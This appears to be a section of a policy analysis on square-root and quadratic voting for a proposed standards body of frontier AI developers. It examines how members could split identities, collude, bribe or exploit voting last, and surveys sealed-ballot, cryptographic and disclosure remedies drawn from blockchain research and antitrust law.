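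Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than weighted voting, but slightly lower on participatory democracy and civil liberties. Those with equal tokens were almost a full point less worried about unexpected outcomes. This is the clearest result on voting power, and it favours equal credits over credits set by stake.

Both papers also state that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have. Neither experiment can support that claim, because no group used one person, one vote. The ratings may also partly reflect people's attitudes to AI. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), an outside comment on OpenAI's programme, notes that satisfaction in the early Inclusive.AI work differed between people who had trusted AI beforehand and those who had not.

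AI developers would have far more at stake than these volunteers, who lost nothing if their option failed. The volunteers' doubts were mostly about what would happen after the vote. One disabled participant expected commercial needs and time pressure to keep developers from acting on the result. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, as of June 2026 researchers had explored community governance of AI alignment, but nobody had put it into practice.

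## Owners with several memberships, and members who act together

The calculations so far have treated the example body's members as five separate companies, each with its own view. But a square-root rule gives an owner a reason to vote under several names, and separate owners a reason to vote together, because either way they get more votes from the same compute.

### The gain from splitting

Suppose an owner divides a stake of w equally among n members. Each has a stake of w/n and therefore √(w/n) votes, so together they have

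n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

An owner who splits its compute equally among n members multiplies its votes by √n. If A sets up two affiliates with 32 units of compute each, they have about 5.7 votes each, or 11.3 together. The other four members have 11, so A regains control of every decision without adding any compute. An equal split gives the most votes, but moving even a small amount to an affiliate adds some. If A keeps 60 units and moves 4, its votes rise from 8 to 9.7.

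Dimitri proves that under quadratic pricing, an owner who splits one budget of credits between two accounts can cast √2 times as many votes on every issue, if each vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning.

The faster the price of votes rises, the more an owner gains by splitting credits among identities. If v votes cost v^k credits, an owner who splits the same credits evenly among n identities gets n^(1 − 1/k) times as many votes.

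| Cost of v votes | Votes with two identities | Votes with four identities |
|---|---:|---:|
| v (votes in proportion to credits) | × 1 | × 1 |
| v² | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| v³ | × 1.59 | × 2.52 |
| One vote per member | × 2 | × 4 |

Switching to a square-root rule therefore weakens the incentive to split if the body used one vote per member before, but creates that incentive if it used proportional votes.

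### Why fees do not stop splitting

On most blockchains anyone can open any number of accounts, and nobody can see who owns them. Some designers have hoped that the cost of opening and using accounts would make splitting too expensive. Bennett and colleagues show that it only slows the growth of the owner's votes. In their model, an owner with a tokens pays p once to prepare the attack and c for each account, which covers the fees for moving tokens into it and voting from it. With square-root votes, n accounts have

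n × √((a − p)/n − c)

votes. The owner does best by leaving exactly c tokens in each account, as much as the account costs. Each account then takes 2c tokens and has √c votes, which gives

votes = (a − p)/(2c) × √c = (a − p)/(2√c)

Apart from the one-off cost and rounding to whole accounts, an owner who splits tokens across accounts gets twice the votes for twice the tokens. Each token adds 1/(2√c) votes, where c is the fee per account, so quadrupling the fee only halves the votes. Bennett and colleagues prove that a splitter's votes grow linearly under every increasing concave rule, meaning a rule under which more tokens always bring more votes, but each extra token adds fewer than the last. Such rules include square roots, cube roots, fourth roots and logarithms.

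Suppose the example body charged a fee worth one unit of compute for each membership and deducted it from the member's stake. A could take out 32 memberships, keep one unit in each and cast 32 votes. With a fee of four units, A would still get 16 votes from eight memberships, while D and E would each have nothing left after the fee for one.

Bennett and colleagues then replayed real votes in five organisations that run blockchain services and let token holders decide on changes. They took the ten most recent completed proposals in each, as of April 2026, and calculated what an attacker would have had to spend to match the votes of everyone who took part.

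| Organisation | Cost with proportional votes | Cost with square-root votes and splitting | Times cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

Flatter rules do worse. If votes rose with the fourth root of tokens, an attacker could match the voters at Uniswap for about $1,300.

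The replay assumes that other voters behave as they did in the past. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters, but they doubt that this would offset such a large discount. More importantly, the replay assumes that honest holders keep their tokens in the accounts that actually voted. Under a square-root rule, large holders would have the same reason as the attacker to split their tokens across accounts. If they all did, votes would again be roughly proportional to tokens, which would defeat the purpose of the rule and remove most of the discount.

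The square root works well against an owner with one identity. In a single account, $74,900 would buy only about 1/259 of the votes needed at Uniswap. Votes rise with the square root of tokens, so an attacker with one account would need about 259², or 67,000, times as much money, which is roughly $5 billion. That is about 17 times the cost under proportional voting. The square root can therefore make a takeover much harder or thousands of times easier, depending on whether the organisation knows who its members are.

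### Members admitted by contract

An association of AI developers can detect common ownership much more easily than a blockchain can, because it admits companies by contract, knows their legal names and can require them to disclose their owners. It can then add up the stakes of all members under common control before taking the square root, which gives A's two affiliates √(32 + 32) = 8 votes, the same as A alone. Bennett and colleagues accept that fees rising steeply with the number of memberships one owner holds might deter splitting, but an organisation can charge such fees only if it knows which members share an owner, and in that case adding up their stakes is simpler.

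Standards organisations already use rules like this. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, treats two members as related if one is a subsidiary of the other or both are subsidiaries of the same organisation. A group of related members shares one vote when the membership votes.

Subsidiaries are easier to handle than joint ventures, because one company owns most or all of a subsidiary. Suppose B and C each put 4 units of compute into a joint venture, J, that they own equally. B now has 12 units, C has 5 and J has 8, so the three have 8.5 votes in total, up from the 7 that B and C had before. With D's support they have 10.5 votes and defeat A and E, who have 10. Without the joint venture, B, C and D would have lost by 10 to 9.

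A rule based on majority ownership would not cover J, since neither parent owns more than half. The body can instead credit J's compute to its parents in proportion to their shares, which returns B to 16 units and C to 9.

Ownership tests also miss members that rent compute from another member. If votes follow the use of compute, A could lease 20 units to an independent start-up on the understanding that it votes with A. A's remaining 44 units and the start-up's 20 would together bring 11.1 votes, just enough for control. A common-control rule should therefore cover contracts as well as shares. US securities regulations do this by defining control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. The body would also have to see members' larger compute contracts, which members may be as reluctant to show as their usage records.

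### Cloud companies that own part of a laboratory

Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. According to court filings that became public in March 2025, Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Later sales of shares to other investors would have reduced these percentages.

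The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has examined whether such investments amount to control. It concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Material influence is the lowest of the three levels of control in UK merger law, below the control a parent has over a subsidiary.

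A standards body could still count an investor and its laboratory as one voter. In the body of five large developers described earlier, with votes based on the compute each used at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have 43.1 per cent of the square-root votes. Adding their compute together before taking the square root would cut this to 34.9 per cent. The combined voter could still win with the support of any one of the other three developers, and would have 50 per cent of the power by the normalised Banzhaf index. If Google and Anthropic in fact vote independently, each has 20 per cent of the power.

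Pooling would therefore give Google and Anthropic fewer votes without reducing what they can do as a bloc. It would also force the two competitors to agree on a single position before every ballot, even though Google had no voting rights in Anthropic. The result would be even worse in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If Google and Anthropic counted as one voter, they would have 56 per cent of the votes under the square-root rule, and OpenAI could never win. If they voted separately, OpenAI could win with the support of either one.

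Pooling makes sense when one company can direct another's vote. For smaller holdings, the body could require members to disclose their investments in one another and to abstain when a decision directly affects a company they have invested in. For example, Google would not vote on whether Anthropic had broken a reporting rule. A fixed threshold for pooling, such as 25 per cent of the shares, would be easy to apply, but investors could stop at 24.9 per cent and gain influence by contract, so the body could treat the threshold as a presumption that either side may challenge with evidence.

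### Separate members who trade votes

Common-control rules do not cover independent companies that agree to help each other. Optimism, a blockchain project, rewards software projects that have already proved useful. In its first round, selected voters divided the money by quadratic voting. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, point out that these voters could not split their tokens among several accounts, but any two of them could still collude.

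Suppose D cares only about an incident-reporting rule and E only about the accreditation of an auditor. Each has 4 credits and, acting alone, can cast 2 votes on its issue. If both instead spend 2 credits on each issue, each issue gets 2 × √2, or about 2.8, votes. That is √2 times as many as before, the same gain as when one owner splits its credits between two memberships.

Large members can gain by trading votes with small ones, because a member's first votes on an issue take fewer credits than its later ones. Suppose A wants to raise a test threshold and D wants the auditor. A spends 9 of its 64 credits on D's auditor, and D spends all 4 of its credits on A's threshold. The auditor gets 3 votes instead of the 2 D could have cast alone. The threshold gets √55 + 2, or about 9.4 votes, up from 8. If B, C and E spend all their credits against the higher threshold, they have 9 votes, so the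 trade lets A win a vote it would have lost 8 to 9.

These agreements require members to trust each other, and earlier work on collusion assumed that members would accept higher costs for the good of the group. Georgescu and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling collusion strictly beneficial if the vote total on every issue stays the same, no member of the group pays more than before, and at least one pays less. They find two ways to collude that meet this definition.

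Members who act together can save credits by cancelling opposing votes. In one example, five members cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an issue, for a total of 3, and spend 157 credits. If they agree to cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3, but they spend only 5 credits.

Members who act together can also save credits by exchanging votes between issues. For example, one member plans to cast 6, 5 and −4 votes on three issues, and another plans to cast 10, 1 and −1. If they instead cast 7, 4 and −3 and 9, 2 and −2, the vote total on each issue stays the same, but the first member's cost falls from 77 to 74 credits and the second's from 102 to 89.

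Georgescu and colleagues prove that such an exchange is possible whenever the members' priorities form a suitable cycle. In the simplest case, one member casts more votes on the first issue than on the second, another does the reverse, and at least one of them has a gap of two or more votes. Members of a standards body would often meet this condition, since they rarely have the same priorities.

Strictly beneficial collusion saves members credits and, by definition, does not change any result. The harm comes when they spend the saved credits, because they can then outvote members who have no such agreement. Georgescu and colleagues consider this especially dangerous in small electorates, where each voter has a large effect. Their main remedy is a ballot so secret that members cannot prove how they voted.

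### Buying the votes of small members

An outsider may also pay members for their votes, in cash or in kind. For example, an AI developer might accept cheaper chips or an earlier place in the queue for them. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) proves that square-root votes can make such bribery cheaper. The rule gives small holders a larger share of the votes, so if the price of bribing them stays the same, a briber gets more influence for the same money.

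In the model, a voter gains as much from the outcome it prefers as it loses from the opposite one. A voter that changes sides gives up the gain and takes the loss, so buying its vote costs slightly more than twice the amount at stake. Suppose a chip maker wants a rule that all five members of the example body oppose, and each member has $1 million at stake for every unit of compute. The table shows the cheapest way to buy a majority.

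| Voting rule | Members bribed | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Votes in proportion to compute | A | $128 million |
| Square-root votes | B, C, D and E | $66 million |
| One vote per member | C, D and E | $34 million |

The square root halves the cost of a bribe compared with proportional votes, though one vote per member would halve it again.

The theorem holds only if small voters do not raise their price when their votes count for more. Austgen and colleagues expect the price to rise in organisations whose members take governance seriously, which would offset the effect. Among AI developers, the price could rise or stay the same. A safety rule costs D the same however many votes D has, which suggests its price would not change. But under square-root votes the chip maker needs all four of the smaller members, and any of them that realised this could demand more.

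### Weyl's case that the rule is robust

Weyl takes a more favourable view. His 2015 paper *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* studies voters who pay with money and so have no fixed budget. A colluding group has an even stronger effect in this version, because each member considers the others' gains as well as its own. A group of M members therefore buys M times as many votes as its members would buy separately.

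In the earlier vote on a testing rule, the rule was worth +9 to X and −4 each to Y and Z, and it passed by 0.9 votes to 0.8. If Y and Z act together, each counts the pair's joint loss of 8 and buys 0.8 votes instead of 0.4. They then defeat the rule by 1.6 to 0.9, although it would have produced a net gain of 1.

Weyl argues that three forces limit groups of voters who act together: the number of members they need, the members' incentive to cheat, and the reaction of other voters. The number needed usually rises slowly with the size of the electorate. The incentive to cheat exists even in a pair. The table shows Y's expected net benefit from voting, excluding refunds, with a pivotality of 0.2.

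| | Z buys 0.4 votes | Z buys 0.8 votes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Y buys 0.4 votes | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Y buys 0.8 votes | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Y and Z both do better if they keep the agreement than if neither does. But each gains by buying only 0.4 votes, whatever the other does, so the agreement may collapse.

If other voters suspect a conspiracy, they expect a closer result and buy more votes, and the group has to spend more to win.

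To estimate the size of these effects, Weyl uses California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, in which millions of people voted. He assumes that a few voters have much stronger preferences than the rest. If nobody suspects collusion and no member of the group cheats the others, three to seven people with extreme preferences could do serious damage. If members can cheat, the group needs nearly 100 people. If the public expects collusion, it needs about a thousand, and Weyl thinks the authorities would probably detect a group that large. One person acting alone would need one or two dozen false identities if nobody expects fraud, and hundreds of thousands if everyone does.

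Weyl did not fully prove these results. He relied on approximations for large populations and said he was at least 90 per cent confident in the claims about collusion and fraud.

These safeguards against collusion are weak in a body of AI developers. In the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, two colluding founders would be a majority. Companies that meet regularly also have less incentive to break an agreement to collude, since a member that does so may find no partners later. And members with a fixed budget of credits can counter collusion only by moving credits away from other issues.

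### Collusion or coalition

Not everyone agrees that vote trading is a problem. The forum post *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* describes two friends with $100 each who both split their money between their two causes, which gives each cause the usual gain of √2 in votes. It argues that secret ballots probably would not stop them, since people often keep promises that nobody can check.

One commenter replies that this is ordinary political organising, and gives the example of the Teamsters, an American trade union, joining forces with the civil rights movement in the 1960s. On this view, it is good for a voting rule to encourage groups to support one another's causes. The reply is that quadratic voting is meant to measure how much people care, and spreading votes among friends gets around the square-root rule that makes the measurement possible. Another participant asks why two groups should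 have more power just because they can cooperate.

The same vote trade can help or harm the group, depending on how much other members lose. Suppose D gains 5 from an auditor and E gains 5 from a reporting rule, and each loses 1 from the other's proposal. They trade votes and both proposals pass. If C loses 3 from each proposal and nobody else is affected, each proposal has a total value of +1, so the trade helps the group. If C loses 6 from each, each has a total value of −2, so the trade harms the group. D and E each gain 4 in both cases, so their own gains give them no reason to avoid the harmful trade.

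A related dispute is whether quadratic voting makes collusion worse than ordinary voting does. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that under ordinary voting a bloc gains little more once its members are sure to vote and know which way. It says that under quadratic voting the bloc also has a reason to buy more votes, and that this advantage keeps growing with the bloc's size. A later addition to the post says that trading votes within a bloc brings growing gains under both systems.

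A reader objects that ordinary voting is the extreme case of a rising price, since members cannot buy a second vote at all, and so gives the strongest reason to collude. The earlier table on splitting supports this for fixed budgets. If two members would each ignore the other's issue, trading doubles the votes each gets on their own issue under one vote per member, but adds only 41 per cent under quadratic voting. The blog's argument is stronger when credits have other uses. Y and Z already agreed on an issue and still doubled their votes on it, which they could not have done with one vote each. A body that gives members a single budget for many decisions has both problems.

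### Discounts for members who vote alike

If members' ties weaken the case for the square root, a body could adjust their votes for those ties. This idea comes mainly from quadratic funding, a related rule for dividing a subsidy among projects. The formula takes the square root of each person's contribution to a project, adds up the roots and squares the total, so many small contributions attract more subsidy than a few large ones. People who coordinate can exploit this much as vote traders do.

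Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, argue that banning fraud would not solve the problem, because the proof that quadratic funding is efficient assumes isolated, self-interested people and fails even when ordinary people are loosely connected. They see no mathematical difference between natural cooperation and a planned conspiracy. They therefore propose that support from a varied group should count for more than support from a group of similar people. *⿻ Voting*, a chapter Weyl co-wrote in the book *Plurality*, extends the idea to votes and states that square-root rules are optimal only if each voter is fully united internally and has no ties to the others.

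A simple discount can show how this would work. Two separate members with stakes of s and t have √s + √t votes, which is the same as

√(s + t + 2√(st))

The last term is the gain from being two members instead of one. If the body reduces that term by a fraction d, the pair has

√(s + t + 2(1 − d)√(st))

votes. With d = 0 they count as fully separate and with d = 1 as a single owner. This offers a middle way for investors and laboratories. If d were 0.14, to match Google's reported share of Anthropic, the votes of Google DeepMind and Anthropic together would fall by a little under 4 per cent.

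The body would still have to decide how connected two members are. The project proposal *Plurality in Practice* mentions financial, cultural and political overlap between voters. A reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, an early design for such discounts, suggests using past votes instead. The more often two people had voted alike, the less their votes would count.

Past votes are a poor basis for the discount in a body with one dominant member. Suppose B, C, D and E have often voted together against A because A's interests differ from theirs. Without a discount, they have 11 votes against A's 8. With a full discount, they have √33, or about 5.7, and A wins every time. A gains control once d exceeds about 0.65 for every pair. The smaller members can outvote A only by voting together, and the discount would penalise them for it. Members might also vote against their real views on minor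 issues to look independent.

Designs that resist collusion are hard to get right even for funding. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found that two earlier proposals failed their test of resistance to collusion, and that a third could use up a person's contribution without increasing a project's funding. One of their own designs, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, met several definitions of resistance.

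The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin adopted a discount of this kind in 2023, after five years of ordinary quadratic funding. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) reports that the discounted system had directed $2.9 million to projects by 2024. The paper's evidence that the discount solved the earlier problems comes from interviews with members of the Gitcoin community. This shows that people can run such a system and accept it, but Gitcoin's contributors were dividing grants, not deciding which rules would bind their competitors.

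For AI developers, discounts based on ownership and contracts are safer than discounts based on voting records, because members can check an investment against documents. Members also don't lose votes for honestly agreeing with each other.

### What competition law adds

Companies that coordinate votes in a standards body may also break the law. The leading American case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), was about a private association whose fire-safety code many governments adopted. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to approve its product. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the steel companies had broken antitrust law, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that their conduct was protected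 as an attempt to influence government.

The steel companies gained votes by adding members, as A would by creating affiliates, and the association's rules did not stop them. The case also shows that a little manipulation can change the result of a close vote. A developer that filled a safety body with friendly members to keep out a rival's auditor or testing method would face a similar legal risk.

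American law distinguishes common control from collusion, much as a voting rule would have to. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire under the main ban on anticompetitive agreements, because they are a single enterprise. A voting rule can similarly pool the stakes of a parent and its subsidiary. A company with a small holding in a competitor generally remains a separate enterprise, so an agreement between Google and Anthropic on how to vote could come under that ban if it harmed competition.

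However, the law covers harm to competition, not the accuracy of a vote. If D and E trade support for a reporting rule and a competent auditor, they gain 41 per cent more votes on each but might not harm any competitor. A body that wanted to prevent such trades would have to ban them in its membership contract and find a way to detect them.

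## The advantage of voting last

A member acting alone can also get more out of its credits by waiting to see how the others vote. When one budget covers several issues, a late voter can see which issues it can win with few credits and which it has already lost, and spend accordingly. This advantage is specific to quadratic pricing, because square-root weighting gives each member the same number of votes on every issue whether it votes first or last.

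### Two voters and two issues

Dimitri gives an example with two voters who want opposite outcomes on two issues. The larger voter has 13 credits and the smaller has 9. The larger voter values the first issue at 10 and the second at 5, while the smaller values the first at 5 and the second at 10.

If neither voter knows what the other will do, the larger voter might reasonably cast 3 votes on the first issue and 2 on the second, which takes 9 + 4 = 13 credits. The smaller voter puts all its credits into 3 votes on the second issue. Each then wins the issue it cares about most.

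Now suppose the larger voter sees the smaller one's ballot first. It has no opponent on the first issue, so one vote is enough there. The other 12 credits buy √12, or about 3.46, votes on the second issue, and the larger voter wins both.

| | First issue | Second issue | Value to larger voter | Value to smaller voter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both vote blind | 3 to 0 | 2 to 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Larger voter votes last | 1 to 0 | 3.46 to 3 | 15 | 0 |

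The smaller voter would gain much less by voting last. After seeing the larger voter's 3 and 2 votes, it could win the second issue for just over 4 credits instead of 9. The 5 credits left over would buy only 2.2 votes on the first issue, where it would need more than 3 to win.

The larger voter's success does not depend on how the smaller one divides its credits. If an opponent casts y_1, y_2 and so on, a late voter can beat it everywhere by casting slightly more on each issue, at a cost just above

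y_1² + y_2² + …

Matching an opponent's votes on every issue takes as many credits as the opponent spent, which cannot exceed the opponent's budget. A late voter facing one opponent can therefore win every issue if its budget is larger by even one credit. A voter that cannot see the opponent's votes would need more than 18 credits to be certain of winning both of two issues against an opponent with 9.

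Kovalchuk and colleagues extend the analysis to many voters, some of them on the late voter's side. In their model, the chance of winning an issue equals the side's share of all votes cast on it. One more vote on an issue then adds

value of the issue × opposing votes / (all votes)²

to the late voter's expected benefit, and it does best by casting votes in proportion to this quantity. It can work out the quantity only if it knows how the others voted, so Kovalchuk and colleagues conclude that ballots must stay secret until everyone has voted. They do not calculate how much a late voter gains, and Dimitri's simpler example gives a better idea of the damage.

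Late voting also undermines the efficiency argument when members pay with money. Suppose Y votes last in the earlier example of a testing rule. It sees X's 0.9 votes for the rule and Z's 0.4 against, and can defeat the rule by buying 0.5 votes instead of 0.4. For an extra 0.09 credits, Y avoids a loss of 4, and the group loses its combined gain of 1. The efficiency argument depends on every vote having the same chance of changing the result, but Y knows exactly how many votes will change it.

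### Four small members against A

Several opponents are harder to beat if they vote alike. If k members have s credits each and divide them the same way across the issues, the late voter needs more than k²s credits to win every issue, which is also the threshold for sole control under square-root weighting. If each of the k members votes on a different issue, just over ks credits is enough.

In the example body, suppose A supports four proposals, and B, C, D and E each spend their whole budget opposing a different one, casting 4, 3, 2 and 2 votes respectively. If A votes last, it can pass all four proposals for just over 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 33 credits and keep almost 31 for later.

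If A votes without seeing the others' votes and splits all 64 of its credits evenly, it has 4 votes on each proposal. It beats C, D and E but ties with B, and it loses that proposal because a proposal needs a total above zero to pass.

The other four can protect themselves by overlapping, though some combinations work better than others.

| How the other four vote | Votes against A | Credits A must exceed to win everything | Result if A votes last with 64 credits |
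|---|---|---:|---|
| Each opposes a different proposal | 4, 3, 2 and 2 | 33 | A wins all four |
| B joins D, and C joins E | 6 and 5 | 61 | A wins all four |
| B joins C, and D joins E | 7 and 4 | 65 | A loses one |
| All oppose the same proposal | 11 | 121 | A loses one |
| All spread their credits over the four | 5.5 on each | 121 | A loses two |

They can do this only by agreeing beforehand, with the same need for trust as any other vote trade.

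### Revising plans between votes

Seeing earlier results does not always help. Dimitri also studies a session in which members take up issues one at a time, vote simultaneously on each, and can revise their plans after each result. If the members have equal budgets and identical values, none of them has a reason to revise their plans.

Suppose each member has 100 credits and values three issues at 5, 3 and 2. In the version of Dimitri's model where members divide credits in proportion to value, each plans to spend 50, 30 and 20. After the first vote, each has 50 credits left for the issues it values at 3 and 2, and the best division is still 30 and 20.

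This result is less reassuring than it looks, because identical members learn nothing from watching each other when each already knows the others will vote as it does. AI developers have different budgets and aims, so they do learn something new from earlier votes.

For example, suppose everyone knows that B has used up its 16 credits before the last vote of the year. C, D and E can cast at most 7 votes between them, so A can guarantee a win with just over 49 credits. If A did not know B's balance, it would have to allow for 11 opposing votes, and its 64 credits would not be enough to guarantee a win. Members also have no reason to save credits in the last vote, so anyone who knows all the balances and positions can predict the result.

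Pereira and Ronne (2019) warn in *End-to-End Verifiable Quadratic Voting with Everlasting Privacy* that revealing old balances partly breaks the secrecy of later votes. Their system keeps balances permanently private while letting others verify that each voter stays within budget.

### When everyone can see the running total

A public running total affects when people vote as well as how. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (Yaish, Abramova and Böhme, 2024) models this for elections in which each person has one vote. The model is based on evidence that late voters tend to follow the leader. In French presidential elections, for instance, people who could see exit polls before voting were more likely to back the expected winner.

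The model has three voters and two turns. One voter supports a proposal and another opposes it. Each gains 1 if its side wins, loses 1 if its side loses, and loses a further c if it votes. The third voter has no preference and joins whichever side is ahead, or tosses a coin if the sides are tied.

If the undecided voter never votes in the first turn, the other two do best to vote early and try to win it over. If it might vote in the first turn, they have less chance to influence it, and both may prefer to wait when the cost of voting is high. A voter that waits can avoid that cost if its side has already won or lost. In simulations, both wait when the cost is above an average of 0.57 in one set of cases and 0.76 in another, which is more than half of what a voter gains from winning. In the higher-cost cases, if nobody votes in the first turn, both committed voters abstain and leave the result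 to chance.

Under this model alone, AI developers would have little reason to wait, since submitting a ballot takes them almost no effort. Quadratic pricing gives them a stronger reason, because a member that waits can save credits on every issue the others have already settled. A large member might still vote early on an issue to draw undecided members to its side.

Some blockchain systems extend the deadline when a vote arrives at the last minute, to give others time to respond. Yaish and colleagues point out that this can dangerously delay urgent decisions, such as how to fix a security flaw. A safety body responding to an escaped model would have the same problem.

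### Sealed ballots and commitments

Voting last gives no advantage if nobody can see any ballot until all of them are in. The simplest way to ensure this is for members to give sealed ballots to a neutral person, who opens them together after the deadline. This is cheap and easy to understand, but members have to trust that person not to let anyone look early.

Members can avoid relying on a collector by committing to their ballots first and revealing them later. Each member adds a long random number to its ballot and publishes a hash of the two, a short code that anyone with the ballot and number can compute but nobody can reverse. Without the random number, others could hash every likely ballot and see which one matched. When all the hashes are in, the members publish their ballots and random numbers, and everyone recomputes the hashes to check that no member changed its ballot.

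McCorry, Shahandashti and Hao built a system with an optional step of this kind for groups of about 40 voters (*A Smart Contract for Boardroom Voting with Maximum Voter Privacy*, 2017). It runs on the Ethereum blockchain and needs nobody to count the votes. Each voter hides its vote with a number, and these numbers cancel when all the ballots are combined. In simplified form, three voters with votes of 1, 0 and 1 might add 7, −3 and −4 and publish 8, −3 and −3. The total is 2, the number of votes in favour, but no single figure reveals a vote.

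The weakness of this method is that the last voter can calculate the result before anyone else. It could then change its vote, or refuse to vote and leave the others unable to calculate the total. A commitment step prevents it from changing its vote. To discourage refusals, McCorry and colleagues have each voter pay a deposit, which it gets back when it votes.

A deposit might not be enough for AI developers. A company expecting to lose billions of dollars from a limit on capability would give up almost any deposit to stop the vote from finishing. A body using ordinary commitments could instead count an unopened ballot as zero votes and cancel the rest of that member's credits for the year. The other members could still read one another's ballots and finish the count.

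Quadratic voting makes secrecy harder because the number of votes on a ballot can identify the voter. In the example body, where budgets are public, only A can cast more than four votes on an issue, so any ballot with more than four must be A's. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, imagine someone who orders a voter to buy exactly $42.13 worth of votes and then checks for that amount in a published list, which would show whether the voter had obeyed even if it had no names. Someone who controlled several voters this way would get the usual discount for splitting votes.

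Park and Rivest illustrate a solution with wax. A voter pays v² in cash for a block of wax with mass v and drops it into one of two closed containers, one for each option. Officials melt the wax before weighing it, so no one can identify the separate blocks. They count the cash separately, so observers can check the total number of votes and the total payment without learning what any one person bought. For real elections, Park and Rivest replace the wax with encryption that lets officials add up ballots without decrypting each one. Park and Rivest do not try to stop voters from colluding.

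*QV-net* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the officials as well. Voters learn only the total and their own ballot, and anyone can calculate the result once all ballots are in. Each voter also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the squares of its hidden votes add up to the credits it spent. Such a proof convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Voting takes a few milliseconds and counting at most about a quarter of a second, so computing time is no obstacle for a small body. The body would still need to prevent the last voter from calculating the result and then changing its ballot.

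### What a few members can work out anyway

The result of a vote can reveal individual ballots even when they are encrypted. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, tested this on 3,844 votes in 31 blockchain organisations where voting weight depends on tokens. Because the real ballots were public, the researchers could try to work them out from only the totals and the voters' known weights, then check their answers.

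Two methods can reveal individual voters' choices from the published totals. The first rules out any option whose total is smaller than the voter's weight. For the remaining voters, the second uses a computer to search for combinations of weights that add up exactly to the totals. Together, they identified at least one voter's choice in 81 per cent of the votes. They recovered every ballot in 90 per cent of the votes with 45 or fewer voters.

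The same reasoning can reveal members' votes in the example body under square-root weighting. Its five members can divide into yes and no in 32 ways, but the published total always narrows these to one or two. In 28 of the 32 cases, the total shows how A voted. When the only doubt is whether D or E voted yes, each of them can tell from its own ballot how the other voted.

Quadratic pricing hides more about how each member voted, because members choose how many votes to cast. In a body with three members, however, each can already work out the other two's net vote, and publishing the total payment as well would reveal almost everything. Suppose one member finds that the other two have a net total of 1 vote in favour and together spent 25 credits. One of them must have cast 4 votes in favour and the other 3 against, and the member could probably tell which was which from their known positions.

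Breckenridge and colleagues suggest adding random noise to published totals and correcting the announcement if the noise would change the winner. They measure the protection by how much a briber would have to spend if they could judge voters' choices only from the published result. Where at least five voters had to switch sides to change the outcome, noise made bribery about four times as expensive. It helped much less where a few voters held most of the weight. In the example body under square-root weighting, one or two members can always reverse the result by switching sides, so noise would probably add little protection.

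Publishing only the winner reveals even less. *Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) proposes a way for organisations with weighted votes to do this while letting outsiders verify the result. But under square-root weighting, A loses only when the other four all vote against it, so whenever A loses, it knows how everyone voted.

Members can also guess how others will vote before the ballots close, because they will have argued over the text of a standard for weeks and will know roughly what the others want. In Dimitri's example, the larger voter could guess that the smaller one would spend its whole budget on the second issue, and could cast 1 and 3.46 votes without seeing the smaller voter's ballot.

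Secrecy still helps by making that guess risky. If the smaller voter expects the guess, it can move its 3 votes to the first issue and win there by 3 to 1. The larger voter then wins only the second issue, worth 5 to it, instead of the 10 it could have had from its original 3 and 2 votes. If the smaller voter chooses an issue at random, it will win at least half the time, because the larger voter cannot cast more than 3 votes on each issue. But an AI developer would struggle to explain to the public why it had chosen at random which safety rule to oppose.

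### Showing who voted for what

Colorado's legislature has already faced a conflict between secrecy and accountability. Democratic legislators used quadratic voting in secret to set budget priorities, and a conservative non-profit sued. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that a Denver judge ruled in January 2024 that the system broke the state's open meetings law, which forbids government bodies to take formal action by secret ballot. According to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*, legislators could still use quadratic voting if they complied with that law. COLab reported that the judge called the method "a useful tool".

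That law does not cover a private association, but the public has similar reasons to want a record of its votes. The founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI plan to run it without government oversight, so published votes would be one of the few ways outsiders could check what each company did. If a developer opposed a test that its own model later failed, regulators and customers would want to know. The members would need a record too, for example to check that an investor had abstained on a decision about a laboratory it partly owned.

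With open ballots, a small laboratory that rents its chips from another member may not dare to vote against that member, and anyone who buys a vote can check how the seller voted. Permanent secrecy would be valuable if it prevented this, but in a body with three or five members it often would not, because the others could work out the ballots from the results. The public would then lose its record of the votes, and small members would gain very little protection.

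Temporary secrecy is a better fit because it prevents late voters from exploiting earlier ballots but still leaves a public record. The online voting platform Snapshot offers it to blockchain organisations, encrypting ballots while a vote is open and decrypting them when it closes.

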